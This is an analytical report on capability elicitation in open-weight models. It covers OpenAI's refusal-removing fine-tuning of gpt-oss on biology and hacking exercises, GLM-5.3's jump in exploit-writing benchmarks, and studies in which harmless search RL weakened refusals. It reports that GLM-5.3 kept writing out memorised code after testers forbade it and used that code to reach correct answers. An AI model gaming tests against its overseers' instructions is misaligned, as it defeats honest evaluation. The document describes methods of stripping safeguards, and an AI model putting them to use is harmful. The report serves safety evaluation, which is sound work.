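The weak result on protocols is harder to explain. The original gpt-oss solved about a quarter of the problems, so RL should have had successes to reinforce. The small rise in the score suggests that either the model lacked the knowledge to solve the rest or OpenAI had too few suitable exercises. The second explanation remains possible because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and didn't fully cover the relevant skills.

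### Comparisons with other models

OpenAI used o3 as its main baseline because it had already judged that model to be below High capability in biology. The comparison used a helpful-only version of o3 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues treated this version's performance as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model, either by tricking the model into complying or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

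The trained gpt-oss was clearly weaker than o3 on protocols. o3 scored 39.2% on ProtocolQA, 11 points more, and 32.2% on TroubleshootingBench, 6.5 points more. On Gryphon Free Response, the two were practically the same, with 72.0% for o3 and 71.5% for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that the trained gpt-oss was one point ahead on Tacit Knowledge, but OpenAI ranks o3 first in the model card. The gap is too small to matter either way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the trained model had not reached High capability.

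The comparison with other open-weight models addresses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what available models and tools already make possible. It covered three Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. After its training, gpt-oss was roughly level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge (75.7% against 74.6%) and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA (28.2% against 23.8%). On Gryphon Free Response, it was within the margin of error of all three. Its only statistically significant lead was on TroubleshootingBench, where it scored 25.7% against about 18% for the best of the others. The original gpt-oss, before this training, also had a significant lead on that test.

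The comparison was uneven because OpenAI trained its own model for the tests and gave it a browser, but ran the rival models as released, without browsing, and relied on special prompts to get past their refusals. The rivals would probably have scored higher with the same training and a browser. The results therefore understate what an attacker could already do with those models, which makes gpt-oss seem to add more than it does.

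A fairer comparison gives neither side a browser or biology training. On Gryphon Free Response, gpt-oss with only compliance training scored lower than all three rivals. On Tacit Knowledge, the original gpt-oss was well behind Kimi K2 and about level with the other two. It was ahead on the two protocol tests, by about three and five points. If gpt-oss added anything to what open-weight models could do, it was probably slightly better troubleshooting, though it was still much worse at this than the experts. In the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

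SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, provided an outside check with four tests of its own. They cover work with dangerous pathogens, common molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average across the four, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

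The evidence for the lead over DeepSeek is not very strong. DeepSeek's model had no built-in browser, so Wallace and colleagues instead used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that appeared to run on a version of R1. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that this setup introduced some uncertainty. SecureBio finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so it did not include them. OpenAI later compared both with the trained gpt-oss and found them competitive.

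Despite the tie with o3, the trained gpt-oss remained below it in overall reliability and depth, according to OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's full assessment. That assessment included longer design problems, tasks for agents and manual probing as well as question sets. Its result seems more informative than the averages, because consistency over a long piece of work matters to someone who cannot spot the mistakes.

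Comparing the models with human experts is harder on SecureBio's tests. Experts averaged 22% on the virology test, but they answered the original version, in which many questions include laboratory photographs. gpt-oss cannot process images, so Wallace and colleagues gave every model only the 101 questions that did not need them. This limitation would also make gpt-oss less useful in a real laboratory, where people often need help interpreting what they see.

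All these comparisons date from the summer of 2025, and closed models have since become much more capable than o3. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded all of the human experts' scores on its question-based tests. The modest result for gpt-oss therefore gives little reassurance about newer models, because the same training could produce far more worrying biology scores in a much stronger open-weight model.

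### Two things that made no difference

OpenAI also tried to raise the Tacit Knowledge score by using more computing power on each question. The model answered each question many times independently, and OpenAI took the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues found that adding more answers did not improve the score.

A simple example shows why that can happen. If a model has a 75% chance of getting each question right on a multiple-choice test, and its errors are scattered at random, a vote among 31 copies would be right more than 99% of the time. If instead the model nearly always gets the same 75 of 100 questions right, and nearly always picks the same wrong answer to each of the other 25, the copies share the same mistakes and the vote also scores 75%.

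The flat result suggests that gpt-oss was closer to the second case, and that most of its remaining errors came from missing or mistaken knowledge. This is not proof, because voting could have helped on some questions and hurt on others by about the same amount. But it fits with the finding that a browser raised this score when further biology training did not, since a browser can supply a fact that all hundred copies of the model lack.

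The other null result is that cutting biology data from pretraining did not seem to weaken gpt-oss's biology much. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had not had the same cut but scored about the same on general science and mathematics tests. They gave o4-mini the same compliance training and ran both models on the biology tests, where gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

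One likely reason is that textbooks, papers and websites repeat the same facts. If a fact appears in a hundred documents and a developer removes half of them at random, about fifty remain, which may be enough for a model to learn it. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer removed a subject entirely. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the cut, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways, and OpenAI did not train two otherwise identical models with and without it.

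Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the biology data did not bring an easy gain in safety, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. The first conclusion follows reasonably well from the comparison. The second is weaker, because halving common material is a different change from restoring the hazardous material that the filter removed. The researchers did not try further pretraining on the removed documents, but they say it might raise the scores more than RL did, since many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

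## Why did RL on hacking exercises barely improve gpt-oss?

OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises, but this made little difference. The model's score on the hardest exercises rose slightly, possibly by chance. With or without the training, it could not complete an attack on any of five simulated networks unless it had hints. In biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, but gpt-oss never refused the hacking exercises, and a browser rarely helped with them. Its remaining failures were mostly general problems, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which the training did not fix.

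### The exercises and the tests

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system. CTFs suit RL because a program can check the flag. OpenAI collected public challenges from competitions and sorted most of them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. It trained gpt-oss on the 264 challenges not classed as professional, in an agentic environment with a terminal and common security software.

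The model could also browse the web. Since people publish solutions to old CTFs, OpenAI had o3 list the websites with solutions to the CTFs used here, and blocked those sites. It also blocked pages that contained a flag or, in most cases, the name of a challenge. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser.

OpenAI used a public benchmark called Cybench to decide when to stop training. A model that practises for too long on a small set of problems can keep improving on those while getting worse at others, so developers often track its score on a separate set and stop when that score no longer rises. OpenAI kept the professional challenges for the final test and did not use them in training or to decide when to stop.

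OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to plan and carry out a whole operation. It rated four easy and one medium. In the medium one, the model had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit a different weakness at each stage. The ranges are simpler than a real company's network.

In biology, OpenAI was mainly worried about novices, but Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from skilled attackers who use AI to run many more operations than they could by hand. The tests therefore measure whether a model can work alone from start to finish. A model that fails them might still help a human hacker who takes over whenever it gets stuck.

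### The scores

OpenAI measured CTF performance by pass@12, the share of challenges solved at least once in 12 attempts. On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI used the public version of o3 for this comparison, not a helpful-only one, because the public version refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests.

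OpenAI ran 30 trials of each of the five ranges, and no model completed any of them without hints. A model that succeeded in 5% of attempts would still fail all 30 trials of a given range about 21% of the time, so the result on any single range is not conclusive. But such a model would fail all 150 trials only about once in 2,200 times. This is good evidence that gpt-oss could not do this kind of work without hints, even occasionally.

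OpenAI's two documents give different results for models that received a rough plan of the attack as a hint. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies some successes with hints. According to OpenAI's model card, no model solved any scenario, with or without hints. The difference matters somewhat because a skilled attacker could supply such a plan.

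OpenAI had no human scores, but Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the CTFs. They consider failure on these tests strong evidence that a model lacks skills needed to carry out attacks by itself. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the trained model was below High capability in cybersecurity, as it had in biology.

### Why the training had so little to work with

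Compliance training could not improve gpt-oss's hacking scores by reducing refusals, because the original model already attempted every exercise. The model might still refuse to help attack a real company. Many people learn security by solving capture-the-flag exercises, so a model can reasonably treat them as harmless.

The browser did not help much either. Even after training with it, gpt-oss did not try to browse in the CTFs 74% of the time, and it found helpful information only 4% of the time, according to an AI classifier that reviewed the attempts. This may be partly because a CTF usually requires the player to examine one particular program and find its flaw, whereas a biology question often depends on a published fact. OpenAI's blocking of websites with CTF solutions may also have made the web less useful than it would be to a real attacker, because those websites are likely to have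 general tutorials as well.

Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues observed had little to do with security. The model misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, or gave up and guessed the flag. It sometimes had trouble using the tools at all. It also dropped approaches that were working and, in the ranges, used the hints too little. They were not surprised that further training on hacking added little, because gpt-oss had already had so much training as an agent.

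That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not test it, for instance by giving the same exercises to a model with less earlier training. It is also a little puzzling, because giving up too soon seems like a habit that RL should correct if persistent attempts succeed more often. Perhaps the earlier training had already achieved most of what such rewards could. Or perhaps the model gave up because it couldn't tell promising approaches from hopeless ones.

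Easy exercises may also have limited the improvement. gpt-oss was already good at the high-school challenges, which OpenAI now considers too easy to be informative about risk. In the simple form of RL described earlier, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If it solves a challenge 95% of the time, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts will contain only successes. OpenAI's own RL method may handle this better, but a model can learn little from easy challenges under any method, and many of the 264 challenges were easier than the final test.

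### Supervised training and choosing among options

OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by an internal precursor to o3. In one version, gpt-oss first reworded the examples in a style closer to its own. In a separate experiment without extra training, gpt-oss proposed several next commands at each step and chose the one it judged best. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or brought the model to o3's level.

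The supervised result suggests that gpt-oss had no strong hidden ability to hack. Demonstrations had quickly recovered the hidden skills of password-locked models, so training on successful examples should have brought out much of any such ability in gpt-oss. The result is weaker evidence about whether gpt-oss could learn new skills, because o3 was only slightly better at the professional challenges, and the examples from its precursor may have shown few skills that gpt-oss lacked.

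The experiment in choosing commands asked the model to pick the best of several options, but a model that often abandons good approaches is probably also bad at making that choice, so it may just repeat the mistake.

### What more attempts would achieve

An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked might keep trying. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benefit depends on the mix of tasks. For one task, the chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula given earlier. The score for a whole test is the average of this chance over all its tasks, so two tests with the same average success rate per attempt can gain very different amounts from more attempts.

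The table gives three invented tests on which a model succeeds in about 20% of single attempts.

| Chance of success on a single attempt | Tasks solved within 12 attempts | Attempts needed to solve 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 93% | 7 |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0.1% on the other half | about 50% | about 690 |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0.01% on the other half | about 50% | about 6,900 |

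If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its chance of failing a task 12 times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%, so it solves about 93% of the tasks within 12 attempts. In the other two tests, it solves nearly all of the easier half and almost none of the harder half within 12 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern in real data from mathematics problems. The chance that every attempt fails drops very quickly with more attempts on any single problem, but the average over many problems drops slowly because some have extremely low success rates.

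Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. (The caption of their chart gives the target as 50%, but the main text and an appendix both say 75%.) They fitted this formula to the scores they had measured:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the inferred chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones.

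They call the estimate naive, and the second and third rows of the table suggest how far off it could be. The tests in those rows have almost the same score at 12 attempts, but one needs ten times as many attempts as the other to reach 75%. OpenAI ran 16 rollouts per task, which is too few to distinguish the two tests because the harder tasks would almost never succeed in either. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the similar practice of fitting a curve to average scores from few attempts and extending it to many. They recommend modelling how difficulty varies across tasks and spending more of the attempts on the hardest ones. Given the estimate of 367, the true number is probably in the hundreds, but thousands would not be very surprising.

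Whether an attacker can keep trying after hundreds of failures depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates targets that an attacker can reset from those that keep a record of earlier attempts. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can restart from the same point as often as they like, or work on many copies at once. A live website may lock an account after several failed logins, or block the address they came from. If each attempt had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 367 attempts would set off at least one about 97% of the time.

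Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction. They think well-funded attackers could manage this many attempts when searching open-source code for weaknesses, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. This protects live systems only partially, because an attacker can find a flaw offline, with as many attempts as it takes, and then use it once on the real target.

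### How much the null result rules out

A gain within the margin of error could still be real, and these margins were wide. OpenAI estimated pass@12 from 16 rollouts per challenge. Under the standard method, a single success among the 16 gives a challenge a score of 75%, because a random 12 of the 16 attempts would include the success three times in four. On a test of 50 challenges, one lucky success on each of two challenges could therefore move the total by three percentage points, as much as the gap between the trained model and o3.

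Pass@12 is also a poor measure of reliability, which RL seems to improve most. Suppose training raised the success rate on a challenge from 20% to 50%. An attacker would then need two attempts on average instead of five, but the pass@12 score would rise by only about seven points, from 93% to almost 100%. OpenAI's main result could therefore hide a useful gain on challenges that gpt-oss could already solve some of the time. The result is better evidence that training did not enable the model to solve many new challenges.

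The training was modest in scale. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers had obtained better results with software that tracks progress and divides the work among several copies of a model. According to METR, OpenAI asked its outside reviewers to suggest only changes it could make within 14 business days. Reviewers suggested choosing among several attempts on all the tests, but OpenAI did this only partly because it expected little benefit from the rest. OpenAI describes its hacking scores as likely lower bounds.

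Other teams have had more success with different models. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 486 successful CTF attempts. Its average single-attempt score across three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. This fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well if, as seems likely, the model had received less training as an agent than gpt-oss and so had more to gain. The gpt-oss result may not hold for other models, since a few hundred examples clearly improved this one.

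Wei and colleagues improved an agent without outside help or a stronger model to learn from. For less than $36 of computing, they raised its score on high-school CTFs by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%. This result differs less from gpt-oss's small gain than it appears to, because the baseline counts single attempts and the improved score allows several, whereas OpenAI's pass@12 scores already include the benefit of repeated attempts.

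The clearest counterexample involves a much narrower task. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator control of a Linux computer on which it already had an ordinary account. In tests on 12 scenarios, run ten times each, the original model succeeded in 40.8% of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 79.2%, and subsequent RL raised it to 93.3%. Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger closed model, succeeded every time.

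Ten of the 12 scenarios involved types of weakness that the small model had practised on, though with different details. All of its failures were on a type that the researchers had left out of training, where it failed eight times out of ten. RL therefore made the model very reliable at a familiar kind of problem but helped much less with an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's professional challenges were harder and more varied than the ones gpt-oss had trained on, so they relied more on applying skills to unfamiliar problems, which the small model mostly failed to do. An attacker who needs one routine skill, and can generate plenty of practice problems for it, might do much better than OpenAI's result suggests.

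OpenAI's figures also date from the summer of 2025. Open-weight models have since become far stronger at hacking, so a similar training run today would start from a much more capable model. By mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

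## Can training for coding raise hacking ability as well?

Training a model to write better software probably makes it better at hacking, but the most informative public example does not prove it. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and its successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that both models share a base model, the product of pretraining, and that every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 was far better at both coding and hacking. However, Z.ai trained it on security tasks as well as ordinary software work, so it is unclear from its scores how much of the hacking skill came from coding.

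### What the scores measure

Z.ai published these results for the two models, along with many others:

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known browser bug into control over the program | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit flaws in several kinds of software within two hours | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
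| Terminal Bench 3.0 | Finish long pieces of general computer work in a terminal | 4.6% | 28.3% |

CyberGym consists of 1,507 tasks built from old bugs in 188 software projects. In each task, the model has to produce an input that triggers a bug somebody has already found, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technology company's analysis of the launch. Z.ai describes the test more broadly, as one of discovering vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). Scores depend heavily on how much the model is told about the bug beforehand. One older agent succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai's model card does not state how much information its models received, so its figures are safer for comparing its own two models than for comparing them with scores published elsewhere.

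ExploitBench and ExploitGym test a later stage of an attack, in which the model has to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to gain some control. ExploitBench covers 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit for capabilities short of full control, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is not the share of tasks in which it took full control. ExploitGym covers V8, ordinary programs and the core of the Linux operating system. When Z.ai raised the time limit on ExploitGym from two hours to six, GLM-5.2 solved 39 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 130, so extra time alone did little to close the gap between them.

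The seven-point gain on CyberGym looks small beside the others, partly because GLM-5.2 had less room to improve. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.3 still failed about a third fewer tasks than GLM-5.2, and a gain of this size is very unlikely to be chance on a test this large.

Post-training had produced a similar jump earlier in the same model family. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, which also share a base model, and concluded that post-training mattered more for finding bugs than the network's design. According to noze, Z.ai's entries on CyberGym's public leaderboard scored 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1.

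### What outside testers found

Japan's AI Safety Institute at first got the opposite result. It gave each model one attempt at each ExploitBench task, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 while GLM-5.2 scored 2.80, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute then read the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that controlled how the software connecting a model to the test handled the model's reasoning, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

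The first result was what METR calls a spurious failure. A tester who had stopped there would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was worse than its predecessor. The institute could not tell which of the three changes made the difference.

The corrected scores are 52.1% and 21.0% of the maximum, close to Z.ai's own 54.4% and 24.4%. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious tier on eight of the 41 bugs, GLM-5.2 on none, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.8 on one. Running GLM-5.3 on the whole set cost an estimated $679, or about $17 a task, so an attacker could afford many attempts. But the institute tested V8 without the other protections of a real browser. It also warned that the model might have seen published analyses of these bugs during training.

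The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its own assessment on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's ExploitBench figure was about 9.8 points out of 16, higher than the Japanese one, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task.

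Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which concluded from its own tests that GLM-5.3 is very good at building complete exploits without human help. So is Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic has some interest in the finding because it competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about releasing such models, but the government testers also measured a large advance.

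GLM-5.3 still trails the best closed models. In Z.ai's own table of ExploitGym results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 tasks in two hours and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 181, compared with 105 for GLM-5.3.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. It had run GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark for an earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, so the older model must have done worse.

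The cheating took place in separate tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, memorised code contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one to find the change. Irregular did not forbid this at first. When it later forbade the model to write out code from memory, GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

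Memory of this kind would help much less with an undiscovered flaw, because the remembered copy would contain the same flaw. Irregular's result is therefore a reason to distrust tests that plant bugs in well-known software. It is a weaker explanation for why GLM-5.3 outperformed GLM-5.2, since the two models share whatever they memorised in pretraining. But post-training may have added more code to GLM-5.3's memory, or made it more likely to use what it had memorised.

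### Was the skill "emergent"?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". In AI research, an emergent ability usually means one that appears as models grow or train for longer, without anyone aiming for it. Z.ai makes a more modest claim in the model card: "As we scaled post-training, cyber capability developed faster than we expected." That could be true even if Z.ai trained the model for cyber tasks.

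Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. So the skill was not emergent in the usual sense.

The rest of Z.ai's account is about the amount and variety of training. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in its announcement, as quoted in the AI newsletter Interconnects' post *GLM-5.3*. Constellation Research quotes another passage, in which Z.ai describes replacing exercise-like problems with ones closer to the real work of engineers and researchers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the gains to more RL and to synthetic training environments. None of these statements gives the share of security tasks in the training. Z.ai's model card cites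 a technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), but it dates from February, before either model came out.

Part of Z.ai's claim might still be right. Axios describes practice aimed at finding flaws, yet the largest gains were in exploiting them. If the practice covered only finding flaws, the skill in exploiting them must have come from somewhere else, and general coding would be an obvious candidate. But Axios also uses the phrase "cyber tasks", which could easily include writing exploits.

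Coding practice could improve hacking ability because the two kinds of work use similar skills. A programmer who fixes a bug in a large project has to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong, write a small program to test the guess, and try something else when it fails. Writing an exploit involves much the same work. Both jobs can also take hundreds of steps, so a model that learns to keep track of a long task should get better at each of them. As in the earlier example of a 20-step task, a modest gain in reliability at each step could account for much of the improvement on long hacking tasks, even if the model had learned nothing new about security.

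Training for coding could plausibly raise hacking ability too, but nobody has shown that this produced GLM-5.3's scores. Z.ai could test it by training two copies of the base model, leaving security tasks out of the training for only one of them, and comparing their hacking scores.

### Was GLM-5.2 hiding the skill?

The comparison also does not show that GLM-5.2 had a suppressed capability. Refusals probably don't explain its lower scores, because CAISI (2026) found in July that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Poor elicitation doesn't explain them well either, at least on ExploitBench, because the changes that raised GLM-5.3's score in the Japanese test from 0.61 to 8.34 raised GLM-5.2's only from 2.80 to 3.37.

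GLM-5.2 may still have been able to write serious exploits on rare occasions. The Japanese institute gave it one attempt at each of 41 tasks, and it never reached the top tier. A model with a 5% chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about 12% of the time. Giving GLM-5.2 hundreds of attempts at each task, as Yue and colleagues did with other models on mathematics problems, would help show whether training made a rare skill reliable or taught a new one.

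The size of the gain matters more than the distinction to somebody worried about misuse. GLM-5.2 was already downloadable when Z.ai announced its successor. Post-training on the same base more than doubled exploitation scores, so a released model can be far less capable than its pretraining allows. Outsiders would have needed Z.ai's training environments, or similar ones, to get the same result.

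### Why gpt-oss gained so much less

A year earlier, OpenAI's RL on hacking exercises had barely changed gpt-oss's scores. The two cases differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any single difference.

One difference is the amount and variety of training. OpenAI used 264 exercises, many of them easy, and gave its model only basic tools. Z.ai has not published how many tasks it used, but it describes a much broader range of work, and Interconnects describes the post-training as substantially extended. Z.ai was also building its main product, while OpenAI was estimating what an attacker could do with a limited budget.

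The starting models also differed widely in ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from the summer of 2025, was roughly comparable to o3 on the hardest exercises. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A stronger model succeeds more often on hard tasks, so RL has more successes to reinforce. GLM-5.2 solved about 3% of the ExploitGym tasks in a single two-hour attempt. If it had that chance on every task, about 42% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. The real share would be lower because some tasks are much harder than others, but GLM-5.2 is still a far better starting point than a model that never succeeds.

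The GLM models count somewhat against Wallace and colleagues' suggestion that gpt-oss gained little because it had already had so much training as an agent. GLM-5.2 had also had extensive post-training, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, yet further training still improved it a great deal. Perhaps gpt-oss gained little because it was trained on only a few hundred exercises, and RL could still have improved it further.

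The tests differ too. OpenAI gave its model 12 chances at each exercise, which hides improvements in reliability, while Z.ai's CyberGym and ExploitGym scores count a single attempt. OpenAI also gave no credit for partial attacks on its simulated networks, while ExploitBench awards partial credit. Under OpenAI's method, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 might well have looked smaller. It would probably not have disappeared, because GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which are more like OpenAI's networks than like ExploitBench.

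The GLM results also don't isolate the effect of RL. Z.ai may have used supervised fine-tuning as well, and has not said how much each method contributed. The gains could have come mainly from training on security tasks, from training on coding tasks, or from a general improvement at long tasks, any of which would raise coding and hacking scores together.

### Can a developer keep the coding and remove the hacking?

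Models with similar coding skill can differ considerably at hacking. Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored almost the same as GLM-5.3 on two of the general tests in Z.ai's table: 88.3% to GLM-5.3's 88.2% on Terminal Bench 2.1, and 67.5% to 66.9% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. But on ExploitBench it scored 32.2% to GLM-5.3's 54.4%. CAISI also measured 32% for Kimi K3, so the low figure does not seem to result from careless testing by Z.ai, a rival of Moonshot.

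On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.3 solved 105, but this overstates the difference in ability. Z.ai calculated the time from each model's usual speed and assumed GLM-5.3 was almost three times as fast, so Kimi K3 would write about as much in six hours as GLM-5.3 would in two. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, still a third fewer than GLM-5.3 solved in two.

So general coding skill alone does not determine how well a model can write exploits. Z.ai's security practice may explain the difference, although the two companies' models differ in many other ways, including size.

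If a model's hacking skill does come from such practice, a developer could limit it by leaving the practice out. Thinking Machines has proposed more generally that some dangerous capabilities arise only if a model trains on them specifically. It bases this argument on biology, where much of the relevant knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which conditions worked. A model gets these findings from particular documents and could not easily work them out by reasoning, so a developer might be able to withhold the documents without making the model worse at ordinary tasks. The company calls this an open question. It acknowledges that a capable model might work out some of what the developer had removed, and that dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly.

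Removing dangerous material from a model's training data is probably harder for hacking than for biology, and probably less effective. A model looking for a security flaw can often read the program, run it repeatedly, and see at once whether an idea worked. It can find out by experiment much of what a biologist would have to read or learn in a laboratory. The gpt-oss tests are consistent with this, because a browser raised some of the biology scores but hardly helped with hacking. The material is also hard to sort. An account of how somebody fixed a security flaw can teach a model a good deal about exploiting one, but a developer that removed every such document would also lose useful lessons in safe programming.

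Leaving out attack exercises may still be worthwhile, since Kimi K3's scores show that a model can be strong at coding without being equally strong at exploitation. But training a model to excel at long coding tasks may also make it better at hacking, so developers should test for this even if they have removed every security exercise they can find.

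## Does training on harmless agent tasks weaken refusals?

A model can become more willing to carry out harmful requests after training that contains nothing harmful. Supervised fine-tuning on agent tasks has had this effect on several models. RL made models less safe in two studies that trained them to search the web, but RL on mathematics and code did little damage. Training is only part of the cause, because connecting a model to tools may make it refuse less often even if its weights stay the same.

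When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to comply, it intended to remove the model's refusals. The risk here is to people who don't intend to remove them, such as a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own software and assumes it will still refuse.

### Reinforcement learning for web search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used RL to teach models to answer factual questions with a search tool. They started with four models that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests: three Qwen-2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The training questions were harmless, and the reward depended mainly on a correct final answer.

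The researchers then gave the original and trained models harmful requests from four public benchmarks. They used another language model to rate how firmly each model refused, how safe its whole response was, and how safe each search query was.

Under ordinary conditions, the training did not seem to weaken refusals. The trained Qwen scored 92.5% for refusal, against 91.8% for the original, and the trained Llama scored 97.1%, against 96.2%. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless search. Asked how to launder money, for instance, Qwen looked up the legal consequences. Despite its high refusal score, Llama sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

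The damage was clearer in a diagnostic test where the researchers got the model to start searching before it could decline. The safety of search queries fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The trained models tended to make several harmful searches in a row, while the original models more often reframed the request or stopped.

These figures probably overstate the effect of training. Yang and colleagues introduce them as falls relative to the original models, but their results section seems to use the 69.6% for the fall in the trained models when the condition was added. The second reading fits their other data better. In a later experiment, the original Qwen scored only 36.1 out of 100 for search safety and the original Llama 27.6, so neither could have fallen by that much if the falls are in percentage points, as an appendix suggests. Much of the drop may therefore come from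 the condition itself.

Training did make the models worse, though. Under the same condition, the trained models scored below the originals in both model families and with both RL algorithms. Each of the 16 training configurations was run only once, but the results were consistent across them.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline in safety to the reward. A query that closely follows the wording of a question often finds the answer, so RL strengthens the habit of writing such queries. When the request is harmful, the same habit produces a harmful query. Over 200 training steps, the models' accuracy on ordinary questions rose while their search safety under the condition fell.

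### The shift inside the model

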